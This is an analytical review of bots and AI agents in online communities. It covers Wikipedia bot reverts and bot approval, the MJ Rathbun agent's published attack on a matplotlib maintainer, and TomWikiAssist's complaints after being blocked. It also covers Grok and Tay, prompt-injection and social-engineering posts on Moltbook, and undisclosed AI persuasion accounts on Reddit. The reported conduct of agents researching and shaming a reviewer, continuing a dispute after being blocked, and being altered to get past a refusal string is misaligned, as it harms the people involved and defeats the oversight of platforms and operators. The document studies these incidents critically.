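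Their suggested explanation, that bots clashed because operators had no formal way to coordinate, holds up less well. *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017) discusses the findings, and Floridi concludes that even good bots need rules that promote collaboration. But English Wikipedia had such rules, and a committee to apply them, for most of the period studied. Geiger and Halfaker report that every real fight they examined had already been noticed and resolved by editors. This may partly reflect how they searched, because a fight that nobody noticed leaves no discussion to read.

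### When bots revert people

Reverts between bots and people need the same careful interpretation. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane studied four English Wikipedia bots over three weeks in January 2019. Humans often reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, but 93% of those reverts also removed a human edit. Typically, one person made a poor edit, the bot tidied up its references, and a second person reverted both edits. Only one sequence in the study looks like a direct conflict between a bot and people. Several users tried to change a page that Cyberbot I maintained, and the bot reverted them each time until somebody moved the page out of its reach.

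The more serious question is what happens to newcomers when automated systems reject their first contributions, and studies of bot fights can easily miss them. For example, Tsvetkova and colleagues classed users whose edits had all been reverted as vandals and excluded them, although they acknowledged that this group included newcomers who became discouraged and quit.

The main evidence comes from *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012). The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. *Don't bite the newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011), an earlier analysis of 400,000 revisions, had found that newcomers contributed less after a revert, but it had not controlled for the quality of the newcomers. If more vandals were arriving, more reverts and fewer returning editors would mean only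 that Wikipedia was turning vandals away as intended.

In the later study, five raters therefore judged the first editing sessions of randomly sampled newcomers, 100 from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. The raters couldn't see when the edits were made. They separated "desirable" newcomers, who were at least trying to help, from vandals and people who damaged articles for fun. A newcomer "survived" if they edited again between two and six months later.

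The share of desirable newcomers stayed at around 80% from 2006, but the proportion of them who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% in the first half of 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same period, their survival rate fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

Halfaker and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of survival when the others are held fixed. For desirable newcomers, a revert in the first session multiplied the odds by about 0.61. If the revert came from an automated tool, it multiplied them again by about 0.12. The standard error of the second estimate implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.97, so the extra harm from tools could be very large or almost zero. A sample of 100,000 newcomers of every kind gave a much more precise estimate, 0.51, but it included the vandals whom the tools were meant to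 drive off.

The regression also can't separate bots from people. The term "automated tool" covered both bots that revert edits on their own and programs such as Huggle, which shows a person one suspicious edit after another and lets them reject each with a click. Most of the tool-based rejections came from programs that people operated.

Later accounts sometimes omit these distinctions. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) attributes the loss of newcomers specifically to vandal-fighting bots. *Beyond opening up the black box* (2017), an ethnography of Wikipedia's automated systems, states that by 2011 bots or tools had reverted around 40% of newcomers who made high-quality contributions. This seems to misread a result from Halfaker and colleagues, who found that tools reverted 40% of the desirable newcomers *who were reverted* in 2010. If about 18% of desirable newcomers were still being reverted,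 as in early 2007, tools reverted only about 7% of all desirable newcomers.

### Did the tools cause the decline?

These results can't establish that tools drove newcomers away, because reverts weren't assigned at random. The tools flag suspicious edits, and newcomers who make such edits may already be less committed than others with the same quality rating. Newcomer survival also fell from year to year for reasons that reverts did not explain.

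Research described in The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's community newspaper, found much the same rise and decline in contributors across 740 wikis hosted by the company Fandom as on Wikipedia. Unless those sites adopted similar tools at the same stage, something else must have contributed to the decline. *MoodBar* (2014) presents strict quality control, along with a growing number of rules and unpleasant exchanges, as the leading explanation for Wikipedia's decline, but notes that several factors may be involved.

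Two randomised experiments have studied newcomers, but neither varied whether a newcomer was reverted. One from 2012, summarised in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), varied the warning newcomers received after a revert. Which message worked best depended on why the person had joined. The other, with 244,060 participants across 27 Wikipedia editions, tested a homepage that suggested tasks to newcomers. Slightly more people made a first edit, but no more of them stayed.

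The bots could provide a better test. A bot that scores each edit and reverts those above a cut-off will treat two nearly identical edits differently if their scores fall on opposite sides of it. Comparing newcomers whose edits scored just above the cut-off with those whose edits scored just below would come much closer to measuring the effect of the revert itself.

Automated policing left some newcomers without an answer, whatever its effect on the decline. By custom, a Wikipedia editor who disagrees with a revert raises it on the article's discussion page, and the person who made the revert responds. Halfaker and colleagues measured how often experienced editors responded within a week. Those who reverted by hand responded 56% of the time in 2010, and users of a browser tool called Twinkle averaged 53%. For Huggle users the figure was 7%. None of the major bots could respond, but 918 newcomers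 made a total of 2,250 attempts to start a discussion after a bot reverted them. Some may have been writing to other editors, because the study counted any post on the article's discussion page within seven days.

These bots also have large benefits. By 2012, ClueBot NG was rejecting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. Without such tools, volunteers would have to do far more of this work, and Halfaker and colleagues expect that quality would suffer.

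### How Wikipedia approves and stops bots

The Bot Approvals Group, a standing committee of bot developers and other editors, has existed in some form since 2004. Someone who wants to run a bot on English Wikipedia files a public request for one well-defined task. Any editor can raise concerns, which the operator has to address before the bot may run. The group usually allows a short trial first, limited to a number of edits or days, so that people can inspect the results. If the results are satisfactory, it approves the bot for that task only. Shoreland's request to remove language links was the 32nd he had made for Addbot.

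Operators must keep responding to complaints after approval, and the group can withdraw its permission if they don't. Any administrator can also temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. The most controversial cases can go to the Arbitration Committee, a kind of supreme court for the site. Many other large editions have similar procedures, and a stricter global process covers small editions without their own approval process.

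Approval can't prevent every conflict, because reviewers assess one task at a time. AnomieBOT clashed with CyberBot II, and RussBot with Cydebot, although all four had approval. The causes were a bug and a forgotten instruction, which no earlier review could have caught. Stopping a bot can also take time. In January 2019, RonBot wrongly added articles about footballers to a list of players with no stated position. Users asked for a block, but its operator seems to have begun repairs only two or three days later.

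The system works much better for experienced editors than for newcomers, some of whom don't realise that a bot has reverted them. It also relies on operators to apply in advance, stay within the approved task and answer complaints. This reliance became an issue in 2026 in the dispute over an AI agent called TomWikiAssist.

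## Reported cases of AI agents turning on users

The two best-documented cases of an AI agent in ordinary use acting against people it met on a platform involve MJ Rathbun, which attacked Scott Shambaugh, and TomWikiAssist, which appeared on Wikipedia about three weeks later. In both cases, volunteers rejected the agent's work and the agent published complaints about them. Outsiders investigated both cases but could not fully determine how much of the agent's behavior a human had ordered.

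### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Programmers download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. By early 2026, its maintainers were receiving so many poor contributions from coding agents that they required a human to take part in any new code and show that they understood it. MJ Rathbun's proposal to make the library faster came from an agent. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that closing it was routine.

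On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the web for personal information about him. Some details in the post were false. The agent also claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by a program that could do his work. It then linked to the post from the discussion of its code. In a second post, "Two Hours of War", it listed what it had learned, including that research on a contributor's history can be used as a weapon.

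Shambaugh compares the attack to blackmail, citing tests in which Anthropic's models threatened to expose an affair to avoid being shut down. Public shaming is a better description, because a blackmailer offers silence in exchange for something, and MJ Rathbun published straight away. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

Shambaugh extracted the account's activity from GitHub, using a method a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him, and published the record on The Shamblog. It shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into that period. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but the plot seemed to show when American users were awake, because the agent was mostly responding to other people.

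The operator then came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator rotated between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific projects. It was also supposed to blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, because the operator preferred reading a blog to receiving messages. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly to the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

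The operator published the agent's persona file in full, and the agent arguably broke a rule in it. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file prohibited being "an asshole" and leaking private information, and allowed everything else. Another line recommended charm over cruelty. The file also included instructions to push back and not to stand down. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to defeat its safety training, but Shambaugh found no sign of one in the file and was struck most by how ordinary it was.

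### Did a person steer it?

The operator's standing instructions explain more of the attack than the persona file does. The agent had scheduled reminders to check for replies on GitHub and orders to respond to them and blog about them, so it was likely to post something about the rejection even without another message from the operator. The orders don't explain why the agent researched the reviewer instead of the code.

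Other evidence mainly counts against a human having written the agent's posts. They have the usual marks of machine writing, such as heavy bolding and short lead-in questions, while the operator's statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. The operator's post also uses curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones. But an agent given a one-line order to go after Shambaugh would have produced the same text, so this evidence, like the timestamps, supports only his low estimate (5%) for a human posing as an agent. It is of very little help in dividing the remaining 95% between an agent acting alone and one following an order.

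Whether the agent acted independently has to be judged from motive and from what the parties say. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to stir up trouble. It also commented on GitHub that its operator did not tell it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. However, it claimed in the same discussion to have deployed itself, so its statements are unreliable.

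However, the operator could post directly on the agent's blog. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. One commenter on The Shamblog argued that the attack departed too sharply from the agent's usual tone and concerns, and suspected that a person was playing a role through the agent. The operator's denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences make clear that a "not" is missing.

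The persona file offers slight clues about who wrote its two undated rules. The operator probably wrote the free-speech rule, because it misspells "amendment", a mistake language models rarely make. The file also included an instruction for the agent to notify its operator of any change. If the agent added the rule about not standing down, perhaps after its time on Moltbook, either it ignored that instruction or the operator forgot the notice.

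The most likely explanation is still that the agent acted on its own, because this requires no instructions beyond those the operator admits giving. Outsiders cannot verify who the operator is, what messages were sent that night, or whether the published file is the one the agent was using. They also do not know which company's model wrote the attack, so no developer can investigate it.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the operator directed the attack or the agent acted alone. Either a person has found an easy and untraceable way to harass someone, or a program has attacked a person who was in its way. The difference does matter for prevention, because requiring the operator's approval before each post would stop an agent that acts alone but not an operator who wants the attack.

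### TomWikiAssist and its operator

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the second case most fully, although its author used Claude to help analyse the long discussion pages. The agent began editing on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March 2026, and created several new articles. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles flagged its work as AI-generated. The agent admitted that it was built on Claude and added a notice saying so to its user page.

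An editor then posted a string of characters that makes Claude models refuse to continue, and the agent stopped posting. An administrator, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

The agent also kept a blog under the name tom. In *What Pausing Tells You*, tom (2026) reported that its scheduled runs had started to fail. Someone removed the Wikipedia goal and restarted the schedule, but the runs kept failing because each one still fetched the Wikipedia talk page that contained the string. The cause became clear only after a complete pause. If this account is right, deleting the goal had not kept the agent away from Wikipedia. The post names the agent's framework as NanoClaw, whereas The Wikipedian names it as OpenClaw.

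Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page. Within a week, Chaotic Enby asked there what the agent was for and whether its operator had told it to edit. The agent replied at length and gave what it said was its operator's full name. This put editors in an awkward position, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing users' identities and has no rule for a program that reveals its owner's. An editor posted the refusal string again, but this time it had no effect. The same editor later found from the code's public history that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts.

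The agent responded with a formal complaint that the editor had called it a "clanker", used the string to interfere with it, and asked who its operator was. The heading included the words "Conduct concerns", and the complaint cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. Because the block kept the agent from filing a case with the administrators, it asked an uninvolved editor to file one. An administrator then revoked its access to the talk page.

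In a blog post of 12 March, *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) accepts the block as fair but objects to the questions that followed. The Wikipedian noticed that the post leaves out the complaint. The agent also posted about the dispute on Moltbook.

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial technology company Covexent. He seems to have left the choice of articles largely to the agent. *The Interrogation* states that he set a general direction and did not review edits before they went live. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that Jacobs told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. Al Jazeera's *روبوت يحرر الموسوعة.. صدمة ويكيبيديا تكشف مستقبل المعرفة*, an Arabic report on Jacobs's interview with the journalist Bill Adair, describes the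 same instruction. These accounts agree, but all come from Jacobs or his agent.

Jacobs's part in the later quarrel seems larger. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that he told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. The article concludes that the agent was merely performing on its owner's instructions. Jacobs's remark doesn't fully support that conclusion, because he may have suggested the topic without telling the agent what to complain about, and he did not say which posts he meant.

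*Tom's Blog*, tom-assistant's page on how the blog works, requires every post to wait 24 to 48 hours and then pass a review by "Bryan". It gives the matplotlib attack as the reason for the delay. The page doesn't show when the rule was introduced. If it was already in force, either Jacobs read *The Interrogation* and let it through, or the agent ignored a safeguard meant for this situation. The rule covered only the blog, so it didn't delay the complaint on the talk page.

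The code change is harder to interpret. Jacobs may have wanted his agent to return to an argument on a site that had blocked it, or only to get its other scheduled jobs working again. Al Jazeera reports that he accepted full responsibility for the agent and felt some regret about its effect on editors, though Gizmodo quotes him calling the ban an "overreaction". "I was surprised how upset some people got", he said in the interview with Adair, which Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) summarised.

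Reports also disagree about how much the agent edited. The agent wrote that it had been editing "at scale" and, in a passage Gizmodo quotes, "for weeks". Al Jazeera also mentions rapid publication, but in The Wikipedian's view the agent kept to a human pace and volume. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both report that the account started in the first week of March, too late for it to have been editing for weeks before the block. Whatever its pace, the agent lacked approval, which was the stated reason for the block.

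### Wikipedia's rule on language models

When TomWikiAssist started editing, an earlier version of Wikipedia's guideline on language models was in force, dating from 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025). It said only that editors should not use such models to create new articles from scratch. The agent's new articles broke that rule, but its changes to existing articles did not.

On 20 March, editors replaced this with a much broader rule. Wikipedia's guideline *Writing articles with large language models* now prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, subject to a separate guideline.

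Many news reports called this a policy, but the page is marked as a guideline, which editors should generally follow, although exceptions may apply. Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2, and *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support among more than 40 editors, which is consistent with a total of 42. Wikipedia editors decide such questions by consensus after weighing the arguments, so a tally alone does not make a rule binding.

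Editors had been debating AI agents since mid-February, in a discussion that grew to more than 140 comments. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* likewise places TomWikiAssist's arrival in the middle of an existing debate. Chaotic Enby, who had blocked the agent, also proposed the new guideline. In *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) report that Chaotic Enby attributed the change to growing worry among optimists about AI. The agent may have added to that worry, but the sources don't show that it changed the result.

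The new guideline would not have prevented the quarrel, because it governs text in articles and the agent complained on a talk page and on other sites. Under the guideline, a machine-like style alone does not justify sanctions. This protects people who write that way but makes it harder to act against an agent that doesn't identify itself. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had been editing a range of articles through home internet connections and ignoring warnings. It stopped editing and an administrator blocked it, without a similar quarrel.

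### A security test that reached a real maintainer

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 also put pressure on an open-source maintainer, but the case is otherwise very different from the attack on Shambaugh. MJ Rathbun's task was to fix bugs, and it attacked Shambaugh after being refused. Mythos 5 was taking a test of its hacking abilities, and pressing the maintainer to accept malicious code could help it succeed. The institute wanted the model to hack, but only inside the test, and did not intend it to target the maintainer.

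A testing institute can normally read a complete transcript of what its agents received and did, so it can check for human steering in a way that Shambaugh could not. But a model instructed to break into systems is already behaving aggressively, so its conduct is a poor guide to what an ordinary coding agent would do when a maintainer says no. The case is stronger evidence that tests can leak into real platforms, where maintainers may not know they are taking part.

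### Grok and Tay

The best-known case on social media involved Grok, a chatbot that replies to X users who mention its account. xAI developed and operated Grok and also owned X. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. It also wrote violent fantasies about a user at the request of other users.

xAI published an explanation four days later. A software update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for about 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions to find out which lines were responsible and named three. They told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, Grok therefore tended to match them. xAI stressed that the underlying language model had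 not caused the problem.

Users, instructions and design all played a part. Some users deliberately provoked Grok, and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, blamed its eagerness to please them. But provocation works far better on a bot instructed to match the person provoking it. Grok was also designed to post its replies publicly without anyone checking them. xAI's explanation, like the statement from MJ Rathbun's operator, should be treated with caution because it came from the party responsible. A few days before the incident, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on 8 July, but blamed the old instructions in its explanation.

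Microsoft had a similar failure in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a teenager. Users coordinated to make it produce racist and abusive messages, partly by getting it to repeat what they told it. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. It blamed a coordinated attack but admitted that it had failed to prepare for this kind of abuse. Grok's instructions, by contrast, would have led it to follow the tone of a hostile thread even if nobody was trying to trick it.

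### How the cases compare

| Agent | Trigger | Operator's role | Main harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | A maintainer rejected its code | Gave it broad tasks and little supervision; denies ordering the attack | Damaging falsehoods about one person | It went inactive on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down |
| TomWikiAssist | Editors blocked it and questioned it | Set a general direction; may have suggested the blog posts | Accusations against editors and many hours of their time | Administrators blocked the account, then its talk page access |
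| Grok | Provocative users and hostile threads | Restored old instructions by mistake, by its own account | Hateful posts to a large audience, and abuse of individuals | xAI disabled its replies |
| Tay | Users who coordinated to corrupt it | Released it without preparing for such an attack | Hateful posts to a large audience | Microsoft took it offline |

The first two conflicts began with a rejection and the other two with provocation, partly because the programs had different purposes. An agent carrying out a task can come into conflict with a person who blocks it, while a chatbot that only replies to people reacts to what they say. A safety test based on insults might therefore have detected Grok's behaviour but missed MJ Rathbun's.

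How each case ended depended on who controlled the agent. xAI and Microsoft ran their own bots and could switch them off within a day. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator let it run for six days after the attack. In the Wikipedia case, administrators could close the agent's account at any time, but the agent continued the argument elsewhere.

Neither Grok's old instructions nor MJ Rathbun's persona file included a directive to attack anyone, but both required a blunt manner. One plausible explanation is that a model told to be fearless will occasionally attack someone. xAI tested which lines of Grok's instructions were responsible. Nobody seems to have done the same for MJ Rathbun, although the persona file is public. A researcher could give the file to several models, show each one the rejected proposal a few hundred times, and count the personal attacks with and without the line about not standing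 down. The test could not identify the model that wrote the original post, but it would show whether such a file makes an attack likely or whether the attack on Shambaugh was a rare outcome.

### What publicity leaves out

These cases are known because people discussed them widely. Longterm Wiki counts about 1,500 comments on the matplotlib attack across two threads on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Shambaugh was also unusually well placed to make the story public. He recognised that an AI agent had written the attack, understood how such agents worked, and had time to draft a reply the same day. If a maintainer didn't know what had attacked them, or preferred to say nothing, the case would probably go unreported.

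Ars Technica, a technology news site, retracted an article about the matplotlib case because it contained quotes from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research the case, they often stopped partway, which he attributed to their safety filters. Readers offered a more likely explanation, at least for Claude: people trying to stop the agent, MJ Rathbun, had pasted the same refusal string all over its GitHub pages, so Claude also stopped as soon as it read them.

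Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many agents are in use. The number of OpenClaw installations would not be enough, because many may be idle or may never deal with anyone except their owner. A useful rate would require knowing how often strangers refuse agents' requests and how often the agents then retaliate.

No dedicated register of such cases seems to be widely known. Matias (2026), a Cornell researcher who studies online communities, asked on the social network Mastodon in November whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common. General collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely heavily on news reports and so miss cases that don't make the news. Platform records would be a better starting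 point. Wikipedia's block log is public and usually gives a reason for each block, so researchers could count the accounts that administrators blocked as suspected agents and read how each one responded.

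## Studies of social networks with many AI agents

Studies of whole networks, unlike case reports, also include agents that cause no trouble. They cover three kinds of setting. Moltbook and Chirper.ai are networks meant for agents, where people mostly watch. Social.AI is an app that surrounds one person with artificial followers. On r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, researchers placed agents among people without telling them. Agents on Moltbook and Chirper.ai have almost no human users to quarrel with, so studies of these networks mainly provide evidence of how agents talk in large groups.

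### What researchers counted on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit, with communities, comments and votes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator signs up an OpenClaw agent by giving it a file of instructions, including one to add Moltbook to its regular checks. At each check, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server, with steps such as reading the feed and commenting.

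*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments that 27,269 agents published between 28 January and 5 February. The study used keyword lists to find social themes and pattern matching to find seven kinds of attack, including prompt injection and "social engineering", which relies on persuasion rather than a technical flaw. The patterns matched 15,915 items, between 3% and 4% of the content.

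Attack posts scored 309.3 on average, compared with 51.3 for other posts. Zhang and colleagues describe this as six times higher engagement and conclude that the platform's ranking system amplifies adversarial content.

That average depends heavily on a few posts. The four highest-scoring posts on the platform all involved social engineering, and their scores ranged from 585,886 to 730,718. Since the sample contained at most 15,915 attack posts, one post with 730,718 points would raise their average by at least 46, nearly as much as an ordinary post's score. The votes may not be genuine, since the top score is about 27 times the number of agents in the sample and another post included working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. Attack posts averaged only about twice as many comments as other posts (8.0 against 3.8).

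Replies to the attacks were less alarming. About 7.5% warned against the attack or reported it, 4.9% complied, and 17% discussed it as philosophy. The 4.9% figure is an uncertain measure of harm, because an agent can write that it followed an instruction without doing so.

In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the company 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. The model first separated out the harmless posts, then sorted the rest into three classes. Staff compared its labels with their own on about 400 posts and adjusted its instructions, and a security specialist reviewed the posts it flagged as malicious. Of all posts, 18.28% counted as harmful: 12.88% were manipulative, 3.7% toxic and 1.48% malicious, with a few left unsorted. The malicious posts included attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to run unknown commands on their operators'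 computers.

The 18.28% figure comes mostly from the manipulative class, which covers flattery, appeals to fear, demands for obedience and hostility to humans. Staff disagreed with the model most often about this class, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad. The malicious class is much smaller but more reliable, and it matters more to operators because their machines are the target.

### Posts hostile to humans

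Moltbook became famous partly because some agents called for the end of humanity. One account, named "evil", posted a manifesto demanding the "total deletion" of human influence. Zhang and colleagues found only 646 posts hostile to humans in their data (0.47%), compared with 13,644 friendly ones (9.92%). The hostile posts are also weak evidence that any agent had hostile aims.

People could order an agent to write a post on Moltbook or write it themselves. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected. About 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have. According to the news site 404 Media, the flaw let anyone post as any agent.

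A few accounts could also produce most of the hostility. 10a Labs traced 5,295 posts containing "No more humans" to two accounts, probably run by one person, and 4,999 of the posts appeared within one minute. This is eight times the number of hostile posts that Zhang and colleagues found in total, so their archive or their keywords must have missed most of this campaign. The slogan began with "Karma for Karma", and the site calls its points karma, so the slogan's author probably wanted votes.

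Three of the four accounts behind the highest-scoring posts, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, belonged to a group of four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments Li first collected. The group wrote almost all of these comments on 5 February. Li concludes that one person ran the group, because its members often commented on the same post within seconds of each other. But their comments were more varied than usual, which could mean that several people ran the accounts.

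An agent might write a manifesto even if nobody prompted it to, because language models are trained on a lot of fiction and forum posts about machines rising against their makers, and a forum for AI agents is an obvious cue to imitate them. The friendly posts are no easier to interpret, because Moltbook's own instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with, and the phrase "my human" was common in early posts. An agent's actions would be better evidence than its posts. In the matplotlib case, for example, the agent researched a particular person before attacking him.

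### Telling agents from people

Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while one that a person prompts at will should post less regularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Li classed accounts with ratios below 0.5 as autonomous and those with ratios above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

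The 54% Tsinghua estimate that Shambaugh cited appears to come from this study. If so, he misdescribed it. The figure is a share of accounts, not activity, and it refers to agents that people seem to have prompted, not humans posing as bots. It also leaves out the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times.

The test has a more basic weakness, because an agent on a timer may post irregularly without anyone prompting it. Suppose an agent posts every two hours from 9 a.m. until 5 p.m., when its operator switches off the office computer it runs on. The gaps between posts are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 16 hours, with a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 5.6. The ratio is about 1.17, so the test classes the agent as human-influenced. Switching computers off at night could also explain why activity peaked during American and European working hours, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that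 people ran most agents interactively.

Even an agent that runs day and night can fail the test if it decides at each check whether to post. If it posts with probability p at each check, independently of the other checks, the ratio is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if p is greater than 0.75.

Li relies mainly on a shutdown in early February to validate the method. After the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which Li takes as proof that people were behind these accounts and came back first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share of active accounts rose from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Li attributes this rise to autonomous agents coming back before people did, which contradicts the first explanation. The restart had also reset every agent's login, so even an autonomous agent needed a person to reconnect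 it.

Moltbook's own checks are no more dependable. *Autoreflection* describes an account, eudaemon_0, that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them less than five seconds after the previous one. No person could type that fast, yet Moltbook briefly suspended the account for failing a test meant to prove that it was an AI. As with MJ Rathbun's timestamps, the speed shows only that a program wrote the comments.

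### Toxic replies on Chirper.ai

On Chirper.ai, which launched in 2023, people write a short description of a character and the site runs it as an agent that posts and comments without further help. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) studied about 75,000 of these agents to find out whether reading toxic posts makes an agent toxic.

The researchers could not see which posts each agent had read, because the site does not disclose how it selects posts for agents. They could not infer this from the accounts an agent followed either, since those bore no relation to what the agent liked or commented on. They therefore counted an agent as exposed to a post only if it had commented on it. An automatic classifier scored the English text for toxicity, and the researchers counted the top 10% of scores as toxic.

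Coppolillo and colleagues predicted with about 87% accuracy whether an agent ever wrote a toxic comment, based on the number of toxic posts it had commented on. Always guessing "yes" would have been 61% accurate, because 61% of agents wrote at least one toxic comment. The researchers conclude that exposure to toxic posts plays a central role in toxic behaviour and suggest monitoring exposure as an early warning.

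Exposure could predict toxicity this well without causing any of it, because some agents comment more than others. Suppose that 10% of the posts agents comment on are toxic, and that 5% of every agent's comments are toxic regardless of the post. An agent that writes 10 comments will reply to about one toxic post and has a 40% chance of writing at least one toxic comment. An agent that writes 100 comments will reply to about ten toxic posts and has a 99% chance.

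The study's correlations suggest that how active an agent is matters a great deal. The number of toxic posts an agent answered was more closely related to its non-toxic replies to them (0.957) than to its toxic ones (0.749). Comparing agents that had answered the same number of posts gives better evidence of influence. Those that had answered toxic posts were more likely to write something toxic. But the agents were not assigned these posts at random, and an agent with an abusive character may be more likely both to answer toxic posts and to write abuse. Another language model classified about 68% of the toxic agents as having no explicit instruction to be toxic, which leaves roughly a third that did, and an agent's description can encourage rudeness without explicitly instructing it.

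Coppolillo and colleagues also found that agents that often answered toxic posts with toxic comments had a smaller share of unprovoked comments among their toxic ones (a correlation of −0.814), and suggest that the two types of toxicity need different safeguards. The correlation is partly a result of the definitions, because each toxic reply to a toxic post raises the first measure and lowers the second. Chirper.ai could determine whether seeing toxic posts makes agents more toxic by randomly varying how many it shows to otherwise similar agents.

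### One person among artificial followers

Social.AI looks like an ordinary social network, but every follower is an AI agent. Users choose the kinds of followers they want, such as supporters or pessimists, and dozens reply to each post. Its makers advertise it as relief from loneliness.

*When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) first analysed 883 public comments about the app from social media, app reviews and news sites. Short verdicts were more often positive (96) than negative (67), but the largest category was perceived risk, with 238 comments. Many of these predicted that bots would drown out people online, or objected that a network without people isn't social.

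They then asked 20 people who had never used the app to try it for seven days and keep a diary. The most common complaint, with 80 mentions, was that the replies were all alike. (One person could account for several mentions.) One participant picked different types of followers to get variety but received much the same answers. Another wanted debate and lost interest because the agents only agreed with him. The agents also did not talk to each other, so participants who usually read other people's conversations had none to read.

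Participants also hoped for sympathy but found it hollow, a theme that came up 41 times. One who was worried about a PhD application got general theories instead of comfort. By the fifth day, another felt lonelier with the app than without it. The number of replies made some people feel like celebrities at first but became tiring, and answering one reply brought more. Agents kept asking one woman whether she had followed up on earlier posts, which she hated and felt pressured by. Another participant felt guilty that the agents were endlessly generating replies for his amusement.

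The harm resembles a combined effect, because a single friendly question would have bothered nobody. It also contradicts what the app's makers promise. However, participants mentioned feeling supported (24 times) and getting useful answers (20 times), and some became more eager to see real people. Yu and colleagues studied 20 new users through a week of diaries, with no comparison group, so they can show what kinds of friction occur but not how common they are. In the diaries, participants described the app as repetitive and tiring, a problem rarely anticipated in the public comments, which focused on grand dangers.

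### Undisclosed agents on r/changemyview

Unlike Social.AI's users, people on r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members, did not know that they were talking to machines. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-generated comments.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts that looked human to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. They told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators informed members in April 2025. In some comments, the agents posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

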